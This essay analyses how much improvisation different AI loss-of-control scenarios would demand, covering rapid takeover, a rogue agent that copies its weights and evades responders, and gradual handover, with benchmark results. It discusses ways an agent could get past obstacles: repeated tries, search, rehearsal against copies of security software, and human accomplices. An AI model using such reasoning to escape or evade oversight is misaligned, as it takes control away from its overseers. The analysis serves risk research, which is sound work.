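# How much novelty-handling different loss-of-control scenarios would demand of AI systems

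## Three ways of losing control and the argument from weak novelty-handling

Loss of control is one of the main risks researchers and governments discuss in connection with advanced AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organizations, uses the term for situations in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

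Part of the disagreement is about how well AI systems handle unfamiliar situations. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents, learn from enormous amounts of text and from practice on tasks, and they do best on work that resembles what they practiced. Some people infer that such systems cannot escape human control, because escaping would take improvisation. Whether that follows depends on how control would be lost, which differs considerably between the scenarios in the literature.

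### What counts as losing control

Bengio and colleagues distinguish active from passive loss of control. In the active form, AI systems work against human oversight, for instance by disabling the software that monitors them. In the passive form, people come to rely on AI systems for so many decisions that they lose control, even if no system ever resists them.

They name three conditions for the active form. The systems must have sufficient capabilities and a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must have deployed the systems where they have the access and opportunity to do damage. An argument about novelty bears only on capabilities, but access can partly substitute for these. A system that already holds administrator rights on a bank's servers does not need the skill to break into them.

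Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* and found no agreed definition beyond this. Some definitions tie loss of control to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". The choice of definition matters because, if loss of control means that a superintelligence takes charge, it requires a superb ability to handle new problems, and the argument from weak novelty-handling succeeds merely by definition.

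Stix and colleagues instead propose three degrees of loss of control, based on how many people an event harms, how badly it harms them, and how hard it is to stop. Deviation is harmful but fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control, such as human extinction, is permanent and as severe as possible.

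Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define loss of control much more broadly. They take control to be the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it, and the AI involved can be far below superintelligence. Many ordinary failures therefore qualify, and Chin and colleagues accept that such losses have been possible for a long time. The definition of Bengio and colleagues falls between these extremes. It sets no minimum on the AI's intelligence but excludes problems that people can easily undo.

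### Three scenarios

In a rapid takeover, an AI system, or several acting together, gains abilities or resources so quickly that it can seize power before governments and companies organize a response. In the classic version, best known from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a single system goes from unremarkable to superhuman in a very short time and starts with almost no resources. Once anyone notices, it faces opponents who change their behavior in response to what it does.

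The second scenario concerns a rogue agent. An AI agent is a model that acts through software tools as well as answering questions, and it is rogue if it runs without the knowledge or permission of those responsible for it. The rogue agent copies its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to other computers, and buys or steals computing power. The responders (developers, security teams, cloud providers and authorities) then try to find and stop it. To succeed, the agent only has to still be running after they have done what they can.

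Authority can also pass to AI systems gradually, without any attack, as companies, ministries and armies adopt them because they are cheaper or faster than staff. After some years, the people who knew how to do the work have left, other institutions have built their procedures around the AI's output, and nobody in charge will accept the expense and disruption of taking the decisions back. Chin and colleagues summarize work by Kulveit and colleagues on this process, in which the economy, culture and the state each lose alignment with human preferences until people can no longer "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This is mostly the passive form of loss of control, although a system with harmful goals could exploit authority that people had freely given it.

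### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skill someone has acquired. A physician who recognizes measles at a glance is using crystallized intelligence. Textbook knowledge also helps the same physician work out an illness that no textbook describes, but that takes a good deal of fluid intelligence too.

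Writers on AI have applied the distinction between crystallized and fluid intelligence to LLMs in at least two ways. *Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines crystallized intelligence as the performance a system reaches with very little thought, such as a single pass of the question through the neural network. It defines fluid intelligence as the improvement on that baseline when the system uses its full capacity for thought. If a model gets 40 percent of a set of problems right when it answers at once and 75 percent when it reasons at length, its fluid intelligence on that set is 35 percentage points.

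Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Trapped in the Past?*, use distance from the training data as their measure instead. They treat recall as crystallized intelligence and reasoning as fluid intelligence. They use chess to distinguish the two because chess programs can score any move and researchers can sort positions by how close they are to games a model has probably seen. Recall may explain good play in positions close to those games, but it is a weaker explanation for good play in positions far from them.

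The two definitions can conflict. A model with much practice at writing long proofs will gain a lot from thinking longer about another proof of the usual type. That gain is fluid intelligence by the first definition, even though nothing about the problem is new. The second definition is closer to what matters for loss of control, which is novelty-handling. Novelty-handling means finding a response that works in a situation for which training supplied no ready-made one. Its counterpart, practiced competence, is reliable skill on tasks that resemble those met in training. Improvisation is novelty-handling while events or opponents keep changing the problem. All of these are matters of degree.

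### The argument

The University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), a press release about a study by researchers at Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt, makes the argument unusually explicitly. The team ran thousands of experiments on emergent abilities, skills that seem to appear in larger models without anyone having trained for them. It concluded that a few known ingredients could account for them: memory, proficiency in language, and in-context learning, the ability to complete a task after seeing some examples in the prompt. According to the release, LLMs cannot master new skills without explicit instruction and so remain "inherently controllable, predictable and safe".

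Laid out in full, the reasoning needs a premise that the press release leaves unstated:

1. Present AI systems handle novelty poorly.
2. People could lose control to AI systems only if those systems handled novelty well.
3. So, for now, people will not lose control to them.

The experiments at Bath and Darmstadt bear on premise 1 but not premise 2, and they cover only models that predate the reasoning models of late 2024. Iryna Gurevych led the team, and her account of the results was narrower than the headline. She said they do not mean "that AI is not a threat at all", only that the evidence does not support the emergence of the complex thinking behind certain threats.

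A remark by the AI researcher François Chollet, which Willison (2024) reproduced on his weblog, shows how premise 1 could be true while another premise is false. Chollet described LLMs as a curve fitted to a very large dataset, which is a strong statement of premise 1. But he added that memorization works "as long as you don't need to adapt to novelty", and that a system can be useful across a set of known, fixed scenarios without intelligence. If so, a system must also be able to cause harm in such scenarios without intelligence. If some path to loss of control consists of known tasks, a system that only memorizes and interpolates could follow it.

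Premise 2 is therefore a claim about every route in every scenario, so a single route that an AI could complete using only practiced skills would refute it. For the premise to hold, each route needs only one unfamiliar step that can't be skipped. If a rogue agent can manage nine steps from practice but the tenth requires improvisation, it gets stuck at the tenth, unless a human accomplice supplies what it lacks or there is a familiar way around that step.

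Repetition weakens the protection as well. Suppose an agent has a 2 percent chance of improvising its way past the hard step. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. That figure is too high for most real cases, because copies of one model tend to fail in the same way and responders learn from each failure. Still, where an agent can make many attempts and lose little when they fail, "poorly" in premise 1 has to mean that it almost never succeeds.

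Gradual handover looks like the hardest case for premise 2, because people transfer the control themselves. Weak novelty-handling might even make this scenario worse. An institution that has dismissed its experts is in trouble if its AI systems cannot cope with conditions they were never trained for. Stix and colleagues count "pure malfunctions", failures that do not stem from misaligned goals, among the possible triggers of loss of control.

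A related but more cautious argument appears in *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence*, a recent post on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. The post describes a continuum from pure pattern matching to a reasoner who can handle any problem and invent new tools on the spot. On this view, LLMs have got further than anyone expected on the crystallized side, but their fluid intelligence is weak for their level of skill. The author once took human-level performance on the SAT, the American college entrance test, as a sign that general AI had arrived. LLMs now do very well on the test but remain mediocre at many other things.

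The author considers weak novelty-handling great news for safety while it lasts. Successful scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims while working toward them, might rely on very good general reasoning. Developers can test a system's abilities, inspect its internals, assign specialized AIs to watch it, and harden the computers it runs on. A system that cannot subtly deceive its way past several such layers would probably get caught. This is a good argument about deception under layered oversight, but premise 2 claims much more. The argument does not apply where the layers are missing or where the system does not need to hide anything.

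The post also hedges its first premise. It notes that LLMs have become much better at chess since 2023, though the amount of chess in their training data probably changed little, and that longer reasoning improves their answers. Both suggest some real fluid intelligence. The author sees only about a 20 percent chance that the weakness seriously slows AI progress. The protection it offers may also be temporary, because new designs that learn from less data could bring a sharp jump in capabilities, and present safety techniques might then stop working. One commenter thought this made the whole situation worse, since a stall in LLMs would push companies toward other architectures, and safety researchers would face the jump with methods developed on the wrong kind of system.

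### How much capability, and which kind

Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin offered a way to compare what different scenarios demand in two posts of 2021. They took seven takeover scenarios from the literature. The first post sorted these by how suddenly AI capabilities rise, whether one system or many take over, and how the systems come to have goals at odds with people's. The second added four characteristics:

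- crucial decisions, the choices that governments and companies must get wrong for the scenario to happen, such as ignoring warning signs;
- competitive pressures, the incentives to keep deploying AI in spite of the danger;
- takeover capabilities, the abilities AI systems would have to use to seize power;
- the "hackability" of alignment, meaning how far short-term, case-by-case fixes are enough to keep systems behaving as people intend.

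The four trade off against each other, so the worse the human decisions and the stronger the competitive pressure, the less capable the AI has to be. At one extreme, a lone superintelligence that starts from nothing and provokes opposition at once must be able to beat everybody. At the other, in a scenario by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, people delegate more and more until they have lost control of the future. Clarke and Martin judged that this scenario requires effectively no takeover capability. Systems that turn on people only after they already run factories and drones fall in between. Clarke and Martin also sketched a variant in which a fairly narrow system has one powerful ability, perhaps in manipulation or cyberattack, to which society happens to be vulnerable.

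The dangerous case for hackability is the middle one, where patches hold for some years, people grow more confident and hand over more authority, and then the patches stop working. There is no disaster if fixes always work, and if they never work, early accidents will probably put people off.

These ratings are judgments about other people's stories, as Clarke and Martin warned, and they date from before LLM agents were in wide use. None of the seven scenarios centers on a rogue agent and its pursuers, but the same trade-off plausibly applies there, since a cloud provider that checks nobody's identity lowers the skill an agent needs. For premise 2, this means there is no fixed level of AI ability below which people are safe. A weakness in AI systems may protect people only if they are careful, and relaxing oversight because the systems cannot improvise reduces the ability they need to cause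 a loss of control.

Researchers at the time also did not see one scenario as the main danger. Clarke and Martin cited a survey that asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. On average, respondents gave a 16 percent probability to the lone superintelligence as the cause, 16 percent to a revolt by systems already in wide use, and 18 percent to Christiano's gradual delegation. The rest went to war, misuse and other causes. Ruling out the lone superintelligence would therefore leave most of the risk these researchers saw.

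Clarke and Martin conceded that asking how capable a system must be obscures the question of which capabilities it needs. Bengio and colleagues write that experts still do not agree on what combination or level of capabilities loss of control would require. Their partial list has seven entries: agentic capabilities, deception, theory of mind (inferring what people believe and want), situational awareness (a system's access to facts about itself and its circumstances), oversight evasion, persuasion, and autonomous replication and adaptation. Novelty-handling is not on the list, although they judged in February 2026 that agents often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles and that sustained autonomous operation was out of reach. They include it through qualifications, as when they describe agentic capabilities as achieving goals "in spite of obstacles", and most of the other entries could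 require a great deal of it or hardly any. Deception, for example, could mean telling a stock lie to an inattentive user, or keeping a story consistent for weeks while an investigator keeps asking new questions.

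## What makes a task demand improvisation

How much novelty-handling a scenario demands depends on its individual steps and on what the agent taking them has practiced.

### New to the agent or new to the world

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2004) distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in human history. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who, never having read *Macbeth*, compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but the girl still had to come up with it herself.

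Novelty-handling concerns what is new to the agent. A method of breaking into computers can appear in standard textbooks and still be new to a system that wasn't trained on it. An agent may also need little novelty-handling to do something no one has ever done, such as using two well-practiced techniques together on a new target.

Whether a problem is new to the world still matters indirectly. Problems that people solved long ago are often familiar to an LLM, and an agent with web access can look up solutions to many of those that aren't. Novelty also affects the defenders, who have no ready-made answer to an attack nobody has seen before.

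*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) similarly distinguishes the ability to handle situations new to the system from the ability to handle situations new to both the system and its developer. If the developer foresaw a situation and wrote a rule for it, the system can cope without working anything out. For LLM agents, developers apply this foresight through the practice tasks and the software around the model.

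Chollet also graded generalization by how far it reaches:

- A tic-tac-toe program that goes through every possible position does not generalize at all.
- Local generalization covers new examples of a known task, as when an image classifier trained on many pictures of cats and dogs meets a new cat.
- Broad generalization covers situations the makers could not have foreseen, within a family of related tasks. Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen is the standard example.
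- Extreme generalization covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

Practiced competence extends only to about the second of these levels. A rogue agent that has to rent a server from an unfamiliar company must handle roughly as much novelty as the robot in the stranger's kitchen, which is well short of extreme.

Any such grade also needs a date, because a step that is unfamiliar to one model may be familiar to its replacement six months later. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025) informally defines novelty as "something that is unknown to another thing at a moment in time".

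### Novelty that makes no difference

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, put these ideas into mathematical form. Let E be the set of world states an agent has experienced, D a measure of how much two states differ for the purposes of the task, and δ a threshold. A new state w′ is a world novelty if

min D(w, w′) > δ, taking the minimum over all w in E.

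In words, even the most similar state in the agent's history differs from the new one by more than the threshold. An observation novelty is an observation that differs by more than a threshold from all the agent's past observations. An agent novelty is a state that the agent cannot match to anything it knows, or that it flags as new.

One of these types of novelty can occur without the others. Suppose a bank adds a silent alarm to its payment system. The world has changed, but an intruder sees the same screen as before, which makes the alarm an imperceptible novelty. Or suppose the intruder sees a decoy server and takes it for an ordinary one. Boult and colleagues call this an ignored novelty. In either case the intruder will not improvise, because it has not noticed any reason to.

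Boult and colleagues tried out their definitions on CartPole, a standard exercise in machine learning. A pole stands on a cart, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole within 12 degrees of upright. Their agent simulated each push and chose the one with the better result. It could not learn, so its internal model stayed the same when the researchers changed the world around it.

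Changing gravity or the pole's length within a wide range did not hurt the agent's performance, even though the agent kept calculating with the old values. A steady sideways force on the cart did hurt performance, because it changes which push is correct, and a larger force hurt it more. If the force is stronger than the agent's own push, no amount of improvisation can keep the pole from falling.

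Boult and colleagues separate these cases by regret, the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best available action. They call a novelty managed if it causes almost no regret. So an unfamiliar situation demands novelty-handling only if another available response would be clearly better than the usual one. A log-in page with a new layout is probably a managed novelty for an agent that has used thousands of log-in pages.

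Boult and colleagues were surprised at how little many of the changes mattered. CartPole has only two actions, though, and such changes may matter more in tasks with many possible actions.

### Novelty from the environment and novelty from an opponent

When the usual response is wrong, the agent has to replace it. *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) illustrates what this takes with the example of an underwater vehicle built for coastal waters. The vehicle enters a new region where unfamiliar kelp fouls its propellers, strong currents drag it off course and chemical reactions near a volcanic vent degrade its batteries. It gets no notice of these changes and has little experience to learn from.

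Langley divided the work into four parts. The vehicle has to keep pursuing its mission with the expertise it has. It has to notice that it is veering to the right by comparing what happens with what it expected. It then has to work out why, choosing between explanations such as a cross current and a misaligned propeller. Finally, it has to repair the faulty part of its expertise. An agent can fail at any one of these, so one that is good at finding explanations can still fail because it never notices that anything is wrong.

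Starting from scratch would take too long, so the agent should keep what still works. Langley (2022), in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, argued that existing expertise narrows the search for a repair if the environment changes piece by piece. A driver used to the right side of the road who moves to a country where people drive on the left has only a few habits to revise.

Langley assumed in the earlier paper that changes are reasonably stable once they have happened. That is plausible for kelp and currents, which do not change because a vehicle has learned to steer through them, but an opponent may change its behavior in response to what the agent has learned. Every successful repair gives the opponent a reason to change something else, so the agent may have to repeatedly go through all four parts of Langley's process, each time with expertise that is already out of date.

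*Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) reports a classification of novelty that partly captures this difference. The classification, from the US military research agency DARPA's SAIL-ON program on AI systems in unfamiliar situations, lists novelty in objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. New actions and goals belong to other agents, whereas events are changes that no agent directly caused. But the classification puts a careless colleague's new action in the same category as an enemy's, although only the enemy is likely to respond to the agent's countermeasures with another change.

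### Feedback, second tries and time

The same unfamiliar step can be easy or hard depending on the conditions. It demands more improvisation when the agent gets no clear feedback, has only one try, or has little time.

Feedback lets the agent learn whether its response worked. A program that fails to run usually produces an error message, which the agent can use to try again, but a clerk who accepts a forged document may say nothing and call the police an hour later. Where success is easy to recognize, an agent can make a lot of progress by trying many things without much insight. In Boden's account of early creative software, programs that bred pictures by random variation easily produced new forms, but a person had to pick the best ones in each generation. In better-defined fields, such as finding leaks in oil pipelines, programmers could state the criteria clearly enough for software to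 do the selecting.

A second try also matters, because an agent that can recover from a failure can learn which responses do not work. If the first failure locks an account or destroys a vehicle, the agent has to find the right response by reasoning in advance.

Time limits how much an agent can think and test. Langley required an agent to revise its expertise faster than the environment changes. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that look for improvements by testing one hypothesis at a time. More intelligent agents choose better hypotheses, but their tests take just as long. Even an agent that always chose the most promising hypothesis took 902 units of time in a physical setting, compared with 9.4 in a digital one, mostly because each physical test took 100 times as long.

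This result depends on Luuk's assumption that intelligence affects only the choice of hypothesis, but a clever engineer may also devise a quicker test. Still, the simulation makes it plausible that an unfamiliar step in a laboratory or an office allows less trial and error than one in software.

### A worked illustration

A simple formula shows how these demands add up over a plan. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

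Suppose a plan has n steps, of which m are unfamiliar. The agent succeeds at a familiar step with probability a and at an unfamiliar step with probability b. If every step has to work and the steps are independent, the probability that the whole plan succeeds is

P = a^(n−m) × b^m.

For a 50-step plan with a = 0.99 and b = 0.7, P is about 0.61 if no steps are unfamiliar, about 0.11 if 5 are, and about 0.0006 if 20 are. Each replacement of a familiar step with an unfamiliar one cuts P by about 29 percent. An agent can therefore succeed at most unfamiliar steps and still be nearly certain to fail at a plan that contains many of them.

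Now suppose the agent gets three independent tries at each unfamiliar step. It fails the step only if all three tries fail, so b rises to 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973. P is then about 0.55 with 5 unfamiliar steps. With 20, P rises from less than 0.001 to about 0.43, even though the agent is no better at handling novelty than before.

Opponents can take away much of this gain, because a failed try can alert them. Suppose each try succeeds with probability 0.7, and half of all failed tries lead the opponent to end the plan immediately. Each try then has a 0.15 chance of failing without ending the plan, so the probability of getting past an unfamiliar step within three tries is 0.7 × (1 + 0.15 + 0.15²), or about 0.82.

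| Unfamiliar steps out of 50 | One try at each | Three independent tries | Three tries, but half of failures end the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.0006 | 0.43 | 0.014 |

The last column also applies to an agent with poor feedback. An agent that overlooks half of its failures and carries on as though the step had worked gets no second try at those steps. Time pressure moves the agent back toward the single-try column.

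Even without an opponent, independence is a strong assumption, because a model tends to repeat its failures, so three tries may be little better than one. But dependence between steps can also help the agent. Suppose the agent has an even chance of being suited to this kind of problem, and succeeds at 90 percent of unfamiliar steps if it is suited and 50 percent if it is not. The average is still 70 percent, but the chance of completing the plan with 20 unfamiliar steps, with one try at each, rises from 0.0006 to about 0.045. A low average success rate on unfamiliar tasks is therefore less reassuring if some agents do much better than average, or if agents do much better on some kinds of problem.

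An alerted opponent can end the plan, but it can also make the plan harder to carry out. A company that replaces its log-in procedure after a failed intrusion may make several familiar steps unfamiliar, which raises m while the plan is under way. The formula doesn't account for this or for alternative routes. An agent with two independent routes, each with a 0.11 probability of success, has about a 0.2 chance that at least one works.

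### Opponents that a fixed strategy can handle

A step can involve a reacting opponent without being unfamiliar. Game theory shows that in some contests a player can fix a strategy in advance, ignore everything the opponent does, and still do as well as possible against a perfect opponent.

Matching pennies is the simplest example. Two players each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails. If the pennies match, the first player wins one point from the second; otherwise the second wins one point from the first. If the first player tosses the penny instead of choosing a side, the pennies match half the time whatever the second player does, so the first player's average gain is zero, even against an opponent who has studied ten thousand rounds. But if the first player shows heads 60 percent of the time, an opponent who notices can always show tails and win an average of 0.2 points per round.

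John von Neumann proved the general result in 1928. Every two-player zero-sum game (one player's gain is always the other's loss) with finitely many strategies has a number called its value. One player has a strategy, possibly a random mixture of moves, that guarantees at least this value on average against any opponent, and the other player has a strategy that prevents the first from averaging more. These are called minimax strategies. Working one out beforehand may be extremely hard, but playing it takes no improvisation.

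The poker program Pluribus comes close to this in practice. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes how Pluribus learned six-player no-limit Texas hold'em by playing against copies of itself, without data from human games. It began with random moves. After each simulated hand, it worked out which other actions would have done better and by how much, then chose those more often. Training took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time.

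The poker program Pluribus does not adapt to its opponents' observed habits, but it beat strong professionals who were free to adapt to it. Carnegie Mellon University reported that it came out ahead over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million playing poker.

The analogy with minimax is only partial. Von Neumann's guarantee covers two players, and Brown and Sandholm stress that nothing comparable protects a player at a table of six. When several players each follow an equilibrium strategy, the combination may not be an equilibrium. Pluribus learned its basic strategy for a limited set of bet sizes, so if an opponent bets $150 where it prepared for $100 and $200, it generally searches for a response during play. The search accounts for the possibility that each player will switch among four styles for the rest of the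 hand. This is a modest kind of novelty-handling, but the rules of poker tightly limit what the search has to consider.

Outside games, a fixed strategy has three weaknesses. It may guarantee only a bad result, since an agent that plays perfectly against overwhelmingly strong responders will still usually lose. It may also be only an approximation with gaps, and people have exploited such gaps to beat very strong game programs. Most importantly, its guarantee holds only for the moves the game allows.

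Improvisation becomes necessary when opponents can change the available moves. Suppose the second player in matching pennies discovers that he can grab the first player's penny. Tossing the coin no longer guarantees the first player an average of zero, because the second player can now win every round. The first player needs something outside the old game, such as a locked box or a witness. Responders to a rogue agent can often change the available moves too, for example by closing an entire service, introducing a new identity check, or persuading a bank to freeze accounts that it has never frozen before.

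The distinctions so far give a rough grading of steps. The examples in the table concern an agent that wants to rent computing power.

| What the agent meets | Example | What the step demands |
|---|---|---|
| A situation that training covered | A standard order form | Practiced competence |
| Something new that leaves the usual response correct | The same form with a new layout | Practiced competence |
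| A lasting change that makes the usual response wrong | A provider accepts only an unfamiliar payment system | Novelty-handling, with time to experiment |
| An opponent who chooses among known moves | Inspectors check accounts at random times | Often a strategy prepared in advance |
| An opponent who changes the moves | Providers begin to require live video interviews once they learn of the agent | Improvisation |

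In the formula's terms, the first two rows are familiar steps. The fourth is familiar only if the agent has a good strategy ready. Missing feedback, a single try or a short deadline makes the others harder, and can turn even a small lasting change into a serious obstacle.

### What can stand in for improvisation

An agent that improvises badly may still get past an unfamiliar step by other means, the most general of which is search. It can try many responses, in its own simulations or in the world, and keep whatever works. For example, the neural network in DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, could suggest good moves immediately from what it had learned, but the program played better when it also searched through possible continuations in simulation.

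Luuk's model gives a rough idea of how much extra search can make up for less insight. An agent with intelligence β picks a productive hypothesis outright with probability β, and otherwise picks at random from a pool in which a fraction r is productive. Its chance of a productive pick is therefore β + (1 − β)r. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, an agent with β = 0.1 succeeds on 19 percent of picks and one with β = 0.9 on 91 percent, so the weaker agent needs about five times as many tests. As productive hypotheses become rarer, this ratio rises toward nine but never exceeds it. If tests are safe and use few resources, the weaker agent can run the extra ones.

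In the model, the pool always contains productive hypotheses until the agent has found them all, which can make search look more effective than it is. An agent facing a truly unfamiliar problem may never generate the right idea, and then further testing will not help.

Many copies of an agent can search in parallel, which saves time when their tests don't interfere with each other. They can also spread risk, so that one copy's failure doesn't end the whole effort. But shared blind spots and alerted opponents limit these gains, just as they limit the gains from repeated tries.

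Rehearsal reduces the need to improvise by letting a system meet new problems in advance, when mistakes do little harm. The poker program Pluribus played an enormous number of hands against itself before it met human opponents, so situations that would have puzzled a beginner were routine by then. An attacker could rehearse in the same way against a copy of the target's security software. But rehearsal requires a good enough simulation. Langley points out that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and failures, may need millions of runs, which is impractical without a simulator. Commercial software is easier to simulate than a particular government minister's reaction, and a simulation will leave out any move that its builders did not think of.

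People can also supply the improvisation that an AI system lacks. Doctor and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that worked in simulation but, in the open sea, kept finding discrepancies between its sensors and its model of the world, which can trap such a vehicle in constant replanning. People made it usable by adding logic that simplified what it perceived, and its existing planning methods then coped. An AI agent might get similar help from an accomplice, from someone it hires, or from staff who think they are fixing an ordinary fault. Inside an institution, help may come unrequested, because correcting the system's failures is part of someone's job.

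Knowledge can often replace reasoning. A mathematician who knows the standard results needs less ingenuity to prove a new theorem than one who has to derive them all. In most practical tasks today, a system with the reasoning ability of a good current model and the science of a civilization several centuries ahead would face far fewer unfamiliar steps than a brilliant reasoner that knew only what people knew in the year 600. Luuk makes the same point about procedures, arguing that an agent with good instructions and enough access can reliably produce large effects without high intelligence.

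Training can turn the results of reasoning into knowledge that a model can use without repeating the reasoning. AlphaGo's search found better moves than its neural network did alone, and the network was improved using games the program played against itself. Afterwards the network could immediately suggest some moves that had previously required a search. LLM developers do something similar when they train a model on its own successful reasoning. A step that once took long trial and error can thus become practiced without the model getting any better at handling the next surprise. This works less well against an opponent who reacts, because they can change the problem again after training ends. But an opponent who keeps using last year's defenses may face an agent that has practiced against them.

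## How well current systems handle unfamiliar problems and reacting opponents

Tests of novelty-handling quickly become outdated because developers train new models on the kinds of problem that earlier ones failed to solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, is now on its third generation of tests. The first two consist of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

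*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores on the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark stayed below 20 percent until 2024. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 93 percent on that version and 69 percent on the harder second version. Vahdati and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that AI systems have a basic weakness at combining several rules.

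The foundation's own paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), casts some doubt on the high scores. Developers can generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train a model on its successful reasoning. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's number code for colors, such as 3 for green, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC. The model was probably already familiar with the puzzles, whether or not anyone intended this.

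### Games without instructions

The third generation, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of short games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and can take a handful of actions, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains what the actions do or what counts as winning, so the player has to find out by experimenting. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers rejected levels that random play solved more than once in 10,000 tries.

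The score rewards learning from few experiments. If a typical successful person completes a level in h actions and the AI system takes a, the system's score for that level is

S = (h/a)²,

with a small bonus for beating the person. Taking twice as many actions as the person earns 25 percent. Official runs stop at five times the human count, where a completed level is worth about 4 percent, and an unfinished level earns nothing. Later levels also count for more. In a game of five levels, the first contributes a fifteenth of the score and the last a third.

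A model that completed only the first level of every such game, as efficiently as a person, would therefore score about 6.7 percent. At release the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent.

The ARC Prize Foundation describes the ARC-AGI-3 games as fully solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers 458 participants and 135 games. The average player still scores far below 100 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones.

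By the summer OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 percent. In September its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 percent on the semi-private games, the 55 that the foundation uses to test commercial models. The same model scored 99.9 percent with different software around it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that with that software, at its highest effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. A system that merely tried everything could not have been this efficient. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games.

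Astra's notes give some idea of how it did so. It recorded each game's objects and rules, along with its own unfinished plans, in an algebraic shorthand that it made up as it went. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze game, then added others for combat and moving patrols as it encountered them. Another of its programs compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. This is close to Langley's account of what an agent has to do when its environment changes, including noticing the change, which agents easily miss.

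### Two harnesses, two scores

A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and carries out the actions it chooses. The foundation's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes of its choice. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features built by the model's developer. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarizes the history when it gets too long (compaction). The foundation tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

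| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Bigio and Sanders had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness then discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol still had access to its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out again what they meant. When Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much text.

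So a large part of the apparent inability to learn new games was a failure to remember what had been learned. The way the adapter handles the game's history probably matters as well. With reasoning switched off, Astra should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet it still scored 96.7 percent in the adapter (bottom row of the table).

Memory does not fully explain Astra's results. Sol had much the same two features but scored 38.3 percent on the easier public games, while Astra scored close to 100 percent on the harder ones, so most of that difference must come from the models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent, because only Sol's figure came from the standard harness. On that harness, scores rose from 7.8 percent for Sol to 62.7 percent for Astra, which is still a very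 large gain for a single model generation.

A harness can also raise a model's score by supplying a strategy that people devised. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a specially engineered harness that took Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. The supplied strategy suited the first game, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would cope with a new one. By contrast, the Provider Adapter's features are general ones that OpenAI also uses in its products. The adapter score is the better guide to what a working agent can do, while the Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies.

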